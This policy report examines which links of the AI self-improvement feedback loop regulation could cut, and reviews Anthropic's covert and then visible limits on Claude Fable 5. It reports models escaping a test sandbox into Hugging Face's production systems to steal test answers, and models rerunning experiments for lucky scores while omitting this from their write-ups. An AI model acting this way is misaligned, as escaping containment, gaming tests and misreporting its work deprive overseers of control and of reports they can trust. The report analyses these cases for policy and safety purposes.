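# Which links in the AI progress feedback loop policy could most feasibly cut

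## The feedback loop and what it means to cut a link

An AI progress feedback loop is a cycle in which better AI improves the inputs to AI development, and those inputs then produce better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI models now write software for the companies that build them, and they help engineers design chips. Income from AI products pays for more computing power, or compute. Each of these causal steps is a link in the loop, and a government or a company could act on one link without acting on the others.

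Which limits would slow AI progress is a separate question from whether anyone should slow it. People who want a slowdown have reason to care which limits would work, and people who oppose every limit may also want to know.

### The four links

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, sets out three of the links.

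The software link is the use of AI to improve algorithms, training methods, data and research code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This work needs no new equipment, so the gains feed back into AI development quickly. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months by Forethought's estimate. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. Most AI compute and most developers of frontier models (models at or near the highest level of capability) are in the United States, so this link is largely within reach of the US government.

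The chip design link is the use of AI to design better AI chips. Forethought defines it more broadly to include research across the whole semiconductor industry, including Nvidia, which designs the chips, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Delays vary a good deal because a factory can often start printing a new chip design at once, whereas ASML must first build an improved machine and the factory must install it. Printing a large stock of the new chips then takes many months. A government that wanted to intervene would need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, depending on the step.

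The chip production link is the use of AI and robots to make more chips and chipmaking machines. If it were fully automated, robots would mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. Forethought expects automation to reach this link last because new factories take years to build and robotics has advanced fairly slowly. Countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, would matter more here than in software.

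Forethought does not treat money as a separate link, but 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how AI products earn income that buys more chips, which run more and better models, which earn more. Frontier companies have been multiplying their compute by three to four each year and their revenue by four to five. This revenue link would operate even if AI did no research. The delay is the time it takes to order chips and find a building with power for them, or less if a company can rent existing capacity. SpaceX now rents part of its data centre capacity to tenants including Anthropic and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* from the research group Epoch AI. Investors also supply money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025 and revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors were covering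 more than half of its expenses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model working on its developer's code finds a way to answer customers with a fifth less compute. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion in 2025 on inference (running finished models to produce answers) and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. A company of that size would save about $540 million a year, enough to raise its research compute by 13 per cent. The company runs more experiments and has a better model about three months later. At that pace, this part of the loop can repeat twelve times in three years. The better model brings in more customers, whose payments help buy more chips. Chip designers also use the model, and their improved chip reaches data centres in quantity many months later. A manufacturer responds to strong orders by building another factory, which opens years later.

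Both short and long delays create difficulties for policy. A regulator acting on the software link may have only weeks between one turn of the loop and the next. A limit on new factories would change little for years, though factories are hard to hide.

### What a developer does with its compute

A developer uses its chips mainly to run experiments, run automated researchers, train the models it plans to release, and serve customers. Most experiments are trials of ideas at smaller scale. Automated researchers are copies of the developer's own models that write code and carry out experiments. All of these uses except serving customers are research compute, and a developer can move many of its chips from one use to another by changing the software that runs on them.

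The final training run, which people usually have in mind when they picture a limit on AI development, accounts for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final runs behind its released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI generates) and models that were never released. These estimates are in dollars and have wide margins of error. Research also tends to use chips less fully than final runs do, so the gap in computing operations is probably narrower. It would have to be much narrower for a rule aimed only at final runs to cover most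 of the research.

The split may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last, since it would multiply spending about 4,000 times in a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. US law does little to make it publish how it divides that sum, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

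### Cutting, slowing and watching

Cutting a link means stopping the step entirely, as a complete ban on using AI in AI research would. Policy can also slow a link, so that the step happens later or on a smaller scale, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one or by capping research compute. The same instrument can do either, depending on how strict it is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, includes a rule that developers must devote a minimum share of their compute to outside customers. A 70 per cent minimum would slow research, while a 100 per cent minimum would amount to a pause, though human engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

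Watching a link means finding out what passes through it without restricting it. Fist and colleagues distinguish watching from restricting and would start with watching, partly because better information is useful even if the feared acceleration never comes. Little of this information is collected at present. The US government used emergency powers in January 2024 to collect information from frontier developers and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models in internal use, but neither state requires anything specific about automated research.

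Monitoring matters to the other two because a government can't enforce a limit on something nobody measures. But a government may learn exactly how fast the software link is running and still have no legal way to intervene.

### Four tests for a limit

Enforceability is whether an authority can recognise a breach and punish it. This requires a rule whose limits are clear to both the authority and those it regulates, and an offender the authority has the power to punish. It is unclear, for example, whether a rule of "no AI in AI research" would stop an engineer from asking a chatbot to fix a bug in a training script. AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult even to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since most projects probably do some of both and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. Rules about countable things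 (chips, dollars, months since a model finished training) have less of this problem.

Verification is how an outsider gains justified confidence that a company or country is following the rule. A rule may be easier to enforce than to verify, or the reverse. For example, a ban on using a company's newest model for research may be clear enough for a court to fine violators, but from outside the building the forbidden work looks much like the permitted work. Satellites can see a chip factory in a rival country, but no domestic court can fine its operator.

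Economic cost covers what people lose because of the limit and who loses it. Fist and colleagues write that a slowdown could delay benefits such as faster growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. The loss depends heavily on where the restricted resources go. It is smaller if chips move from research to customers, where they keep earning money and spread existing AI more widely, than if they sit idle.

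The effect of restricting a link is how much AI progress slows once everyone has adjusted. They adjust by substitution, which means shifting effort or money to an unrestricted link, developer or country. Suppose a law completely cuts a link that accounts for a third of AI progress. If developers recover half the loss by putting the freed staff and chips to other uses, progress slows by a sixth.

Some of this substitution would happen without any law. Forethought expects developers to pursue the quickest improvements first and move to slower ones, such as chip design, as those run out. A limit on software would make them switch sooner. Companies can also substitute while complying with a rule. For example, a company that must reserve most of its compute for customers could have an outside firm use that compute to generate synthetic data, then buy the data. AI Futures Project would therefore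 have companies agree not to buy any synthetic data. The substitution that harms safety most is a shift towards less careful developers, since a limit that binds only the cautious ones can leave the pace of progress almost unchanged and let others take the lead.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by early August. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it on the blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, with a first-day tally in which signatories made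 up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were heavily over-represented among the signatories.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their concern was what this report calls the software link, and they did not mention chips or revenue.

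The letter's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they named no threshold or specific limit. Fist and colleagues call "pacing" vague for that reason. Dean Ball, a signatory and head of strategic futures at OpenAI, seems to have had in mind only a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, judging by a remark quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* on thezvi. Others thought the letter too soft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, wanted it to mention an option to stop.

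The signatories had an audience because OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models did this to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The signatories' point about competition also explains why companies that could stop on their own were asking for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. The requests have since become more direct. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

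### The case for cutting nothing

The US government's main objection to a pause has been China. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). AI Futures Project replies that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying American work.

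Other critics distrust the people calling for a slowdown. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop seeking an antitrust exemption and a government approval process in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks considers product liability and market pressure sufficient discipline. His position reflects an old suspicion that large companies welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects on principle, and told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

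*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fullest case against delay. It argues that a delay would deprive billions of people now alive of medical and economic gains. It also argues that a halt would mostly interrupt learning, since technologies such as aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through wide use, which exposed their faults. This second claim is weaker for the software link than for AI in general, because the public gets no experience with a model that a company keeps for its own research. The essay accepts that a one-year delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. It rejects a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime of disease and old age that AI-driven medicine could have prevented.

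## How much AI progress runs through each link

A law that cuts a link can remove only the progress that runs through it. The software link has by far the most evidence, though nearly all of it comes from one company, Anthropic. There are rough estimates for chips and hardly any for revenue. Whether a link compounds also matters, because a compounding link that adds a modest amount today could account for most of the progress in three years.

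### When the software link accelerates by itself

Better AI can do more AI research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last because researchers pick the easy ones first. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) expresses the balance between these effects as r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

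Let S be software quality and R the total research effort so far, in units that make both equal to 1 today. Then S = R^r. Doubling S requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research, and the effort it supplies each month grows in proportion to its quality. After one doubling, it supplies twice as much effort each month, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, this ratio is less than 1, so each doubling is faster than the last and progress accelerates even with no new chips.

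If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so a first doubling of six months is followed by one of 5.3 months and then one of 4.8. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the second takes 8.1 months and the third 10.9. Software still improves in that case, but more and more slowly.

If the law bans AI from doing research, better software no longer increases research effort. With a fixed human staff, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last.

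| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, AI does the research | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| The same, fixed human staff | 1.78 | 2.69 |
| Time for five doublings, AI does the research | 24 months | 59 months |
| Time for five doublings, fixed human staff | 130 months | 498 months |

The table gives every case a first doubling of six months, which overstates how fast the human staff would start, since people work more slowly without AI. Companies could also hire more people. If the total human effort to date doubled every year, software would double at a constant pace, every 10 months at r = 1.2 and every 17 months at r = 0.7. The ban has a large effect in both columns. Even if r is below 1, so that software alone would not cause an intelligence explosion, a ban on AI research should still slow software progress a great deal once AI does most of the research.

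Nobody has measured r for the research that AI companies do now. Forethought drew on older data, which gave about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a mathematical method used in planning. It then adjusted these figures upwards, because better software can also do things that older software could not, and downwards, because researchers have limited compute for experiments. One resulting estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Another review of the evidence gives a range from 0.5 to 2. Forethought puts the chance that the software link could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. Both ranges include 1, so it is hard to be more definite. Any acceleration would eventually end, because r falls as software approaches physical limits.

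### What AI contributes to research now

The formula assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the most detailed internal data on how much of the research AI does. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

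Research output grows by less than the eightfold increase in code, and Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole process. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the researcher gets only about 1.8 times as much work done, because the other half takes as long as before. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

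Staff opinion is weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

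Anthropic also tests each new model on how much it can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In this test the model is given a goal and scored on speed. Models do less well when they must choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked models for a better one. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

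A newer model can help even people who already have an older one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covers only one task, of a kind that suits AI, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole, but random assignment is rare in this field.

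METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

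The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who saw only released models would have underestimated the speed.

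METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a complete cut would slow Anthropic today. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, a slowdown of 38 per cent. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives a slowdown of 23 per cent. Both estimates exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025, and both would rise if the link is compounding.

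### Whether AI can invent new methods

Speeding up researchers falls far short of replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of replacement that Epoch AI ran in October 2026. The researchers took a recent training technique that people had invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen it, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and asked them for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

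Sol's best method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but it also made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for this and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out, so people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique during training still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

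In the case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents made progress on tasks that are easy to check but fell short on open-ended research, which fits METR's results. The test covered only two models and one technique, and a model may well pass it before long. For now, Anthropic's researchers supply the direction and judgement, AI does much of the rest, and the company moves faster without having automated its research. A law aimed only at fully autonomous AI research would therefore miss most of the progress that currently runs through the software link.

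### Whether scarce compute would hold back automated researchers

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of that number have typically been too high. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

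*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's performance with a sixth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had estimated a doubling time of about six months, between one estimate of eight months based on training efficiency and another of just under four based on the cost of running models. If the compute behind each new model grew as fast as frontier companies' total compute, three- to fourfold a year, algorithms would supply about three fifths of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. That share is an upper limit on what the software link could contribute, since people still find many of the algorithms.

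Large gains from algorithms make it harder to control AI by monitoring large stocks of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) worries that clusters too small for an international agreement to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. A commenter points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

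Kaplan's two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to test their ideas for better algorithms. If AI supplies a hundred times as many researchers but the number of chips stays the same, many researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this would slow them depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 12.6 times as fast.

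Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the labour needed to produce it. To double the pace of overall progress, Anthropic must find better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the multiple today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The two estimates are close, but Cotra's rests on a simple assumed formula and the staff's on impressions of their own work.

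Fixed compute also makes it harder for the software link to accelerate. If research effort rises only with quality^0.55, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, and r must exceed 1.8 instead of 1. The figure of 1.4 from image recognition would then fall short. (Forethought's adjusted figure of 1.2 already allows for limited compute, so it would be wrong to count the obstacle twice.)

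Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of software quality lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, r again needs only to exceed 1. Forethought makes a similar argument about the months it takes to train each new model, which more efficient methods could shorten. But better algorithms allow more experiments only if small experiments are informative. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs always use all the compute available, then greater efficiency does not increase the number of experiments they can run. The formula itself could also have the wrong form. Labour may replace compute only up to a point, in which case progress reaches a limit however many automated researchers there are.

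Nobody has the data to settle how much AI progress depends on each link. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the existing debate relies on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a developer could give similar research teams very different amounts of compute and see how much less the teams with less compute discovered.

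The relative contributions of AI labour and compute affect which limit would work. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. He concludes that this favours restricting research compute. On his figure, removing AI labour alone would slow Anthropic by less than 24 per cent, instead of 38 per cent. But he infers the extra compute from the company's incentives. If AI labour is what makes that compute worth buying, banning AI labour in research would also make the compute less valuable and remove part of its contribution.

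### Chips and revenue

Chips have no equivalent of METR's assessment, and Forethought's estimates rely on history and much judgement. Its estimate for the chip design link starts from past hardware progress, where r was about 5 for all research inputs together. Human thinking made up perhaps 60 per cent of those inputs, which brings r down to 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because the easy discoveries run out, and lowers it further because experts think current chipmaking methods are nearing their physical limits. It gives the chip design link about a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

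For the chip production link, it gives odds of about 80 per cent. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is at least about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though in the past new technology has more than made up for such scarcity. All of these odds assume that AI has fully automated the work and that no law or custom hinders it.

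These odds rise from software to chip production, but the links are likely to matter in the opposite order. When r is high, each doubling is much shorter than the last, but the first may still take years. Suppose the first doubling takes six months for software, with r at 1.2, and two years for chip design, with r at 4. After about 38 months, software has doubled ten times and chip technology twice. The two-year figure is only an illustration, but delays are much longer in the chip links than in software. Limiting chip design or production would slow AI progress only a little over the next few years, but possibly a great deal after that.

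Forethought adds the r values of links that operate together, so cutting even a weak link can matter. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip design 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would reach 1.2 and accelerate. Cutting either one would stop the acceleration. But if chip design has an r near 4, progress could still accelerate after the software link was cut completely, though at the slower pace at which new chips arrive. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip design together and about 90 per cent for all three links.

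The revenue link already operates at scale. Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 covered by Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

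Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on this link could slow software progress. Suppose a rule on spending cut the growth of research compute from 3.5-fold to twofold a year. After one year, developers would have 57 per cent of the research compute they would otherwise have had, and software progress would be about 22 per cent slower. After two years, it would be about 40 per cent slower. Smaller training runs would slow progress further. The effect would build up over time, whereas a ban on AI research would have most of its effect at once.

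That example assumes that the rule would reduce compute, but there are no good measurements of whether it would. Investors, who covered much of Anthropic's spending in 2025, might replace some of the lost income. There is also no good estimate of how long a dollar of revenue takes to become working research compute, or of how much revenue growth comes from better models rather than more people using existing ones. Outsiders may learn more about how chips are used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs, and says that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

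## Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 to build other frontier models

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted part of the software link for its customers, while its own staff stayed free to use the same model. No law required this, so the case shows how much a supplier can achieve on its own. On 9 June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model only vetted partners could use. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that check each request for sensitive topics, including the development of other frontier models.

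### From a hidden limit to a visible one

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, gives three examples of restricted work: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Pretraining pipelines prepare the data for a model's main training and feed it in. Distributed training infrastructure is the software that spreads a training run across many chips. The limit therefore also applied to the chip design link in the feedback loop.

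At launch, Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to customers who asked for help with such work, and did not tell them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reprints the original wording. Anthropic planned to alter the customer's prompt, to use "steering vectors", which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or to fine-tune a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

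Anthropic handled other sensitive requests openly. If a classifier flagged a request involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the customer saw a notice. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described these limits but left out the one on frontier development, which readers found on page 13 of the system card.

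The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 drew angry responses within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the limit "appalling". Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that it made AI safety look more like an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that researchers on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI side of their work.

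Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began using the same visible switch for frontier development as for the other topics. Developers using Claude's API get a refusal with a stated reason and can choose to have an older model answer. The revised system card no longer includes an estimate of how much traffic the limit affects.

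The restriction itself remains in place and also applies to the newer Fable 5.1. A US government order kept both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for most of the rest of June. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, describes a "narrow set" of tasks. It still lists distributed training and chip design, and adds writing kernels (the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips".

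### The contract behind the limit

Customers had already agreed not to do most of this. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop products that compete with the company's services, including by training AI models. The commercial terms also restrict developing competing models, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*.

OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Its business terms made exceptions for fine-tuning on OpenAI's own platform and for models that mainly classify data, provided the customer kept those models in-house. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from using the service to develop competing models and from trying to extract the models behind it.

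All these clauses are based on competition, which is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that sells a harmless chatbot could be in breach, while a developer that trains a dangerous model but never sells it could argue that it isn't competing with anyone. A law would need a different threshold, such as compute or capability.

Only the supplier can enforce this kind of clause. It can close the customer's account or sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit requires it to identify the customer, find a court with jurisdiction over them and show what it lost. A government has no rights under the contract, and the supplier is free to ignore a breach or waive the clause for a business partner.

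A classifier needs none of that, because it acts on the request before anyone knows who sent it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are nearly useless.

### Whether a classifier can recognise frontier development

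mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, argues that training code carries no sign of scale that a classifier could detect. Code that coordinates several chips follows the same patterns whether someone is training a frontier model or a small one for their own product. This is convincing for a single short question. It is less so when Claude works through a whole codebase, since Anthropic's classifiers also check the files that the model reads, and one of those files might specify ten thousand chips. Even then, chip purchases and cloud bills would be better evidence of a developer's size.

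Anthropic's examples define the restricted work by task, which avoids the hard problem of telling safety research from research that makes models more capable. As a result, the restrictions don't match risk very closely. A safety researcher who needs to train a model across many chips may lose access to Fable 5, while an engineer at a rival company who wants ideas for a better training method may keep it. Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so a limit on infrastructure and chip design could leave much of the software link unrestricted.

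Errors are also hard to avoid because frontier development is rare. Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 requests concern it and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of them. If the classifier also wrongly flags one in every thousand other requests, it flags about ten harmless requests for every 2.7 it correctly detects, so nearly four fifths of flagged requests are harmless. To reduce that share to a tenth, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 3 in every 100,000 harmless requests.

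Anthropic chose secrecy partly to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that a visible limit has to be more robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks the hidden limit was much worse, and he would prefer a visible one even if it affected ten times as many requests. A customer who knows that secret limits exist has reason to suspect one whenever Claude gives a strange answer about machine learning.

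I find no published count that could have settled such suspicions.

*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently. Outsiders could not tell whether the limit was responsible, nor could a regulator have told without access to Anthropic's records.

When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that customers might see more false positives. By September it counted frontier development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, though its help page gives no figure. Because of those low rates, it charges for blocked requests in this category even if Claude has produced no output. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger a block, so a customer may pay for a mistaken refusal and then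 for an older model's answer.

The classifiers as a group have caused other problems. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but some of their errors were crude. A journalist at Understanding AI lost access to Fable 5 for asking "What is protein?" Independent testers also had trouble measuring the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93 to 56 per cent when testers counted refusals as failures. Anthropic also began storing customers' prompts and answers for 30 days to support the safeguards. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 as a result, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has since offered eligible business customers a way to avoid this storage.

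### Rivals with other models

A supplier that restricts its model deprives a rival only of that model's advantage over the best alternative, which may be small. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Anthropic's coding tool passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, while OpenAI's tool, running GPT-5.5, passed 23.8 per cent. OpenAI's engineers would have lost little on such work by staying with their own model.

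The limits could slow a developer more if it has no strong model of its own. Suppose it has to use Opus 4.6 for a tenth of its research, and that this tenth takes 1.8 times as long as it would with Fable 5, roughly the gap in METR's pilot. Its research overall would then take about 8 per cent longer. The actual delay would probably be smaller, since Anthropic offers blocked customers the newer Opus 4.8 and they can also use other suppliers' models.

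Open-weight models weaken the limit further, because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without a supplier seeing the requests. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert writes that Anthropic's decision strengthened his colleagues' motivation to build open models, because they want models they can trust and modify. If many developers respond this way, the limit will have helped create substitutes for Claude.

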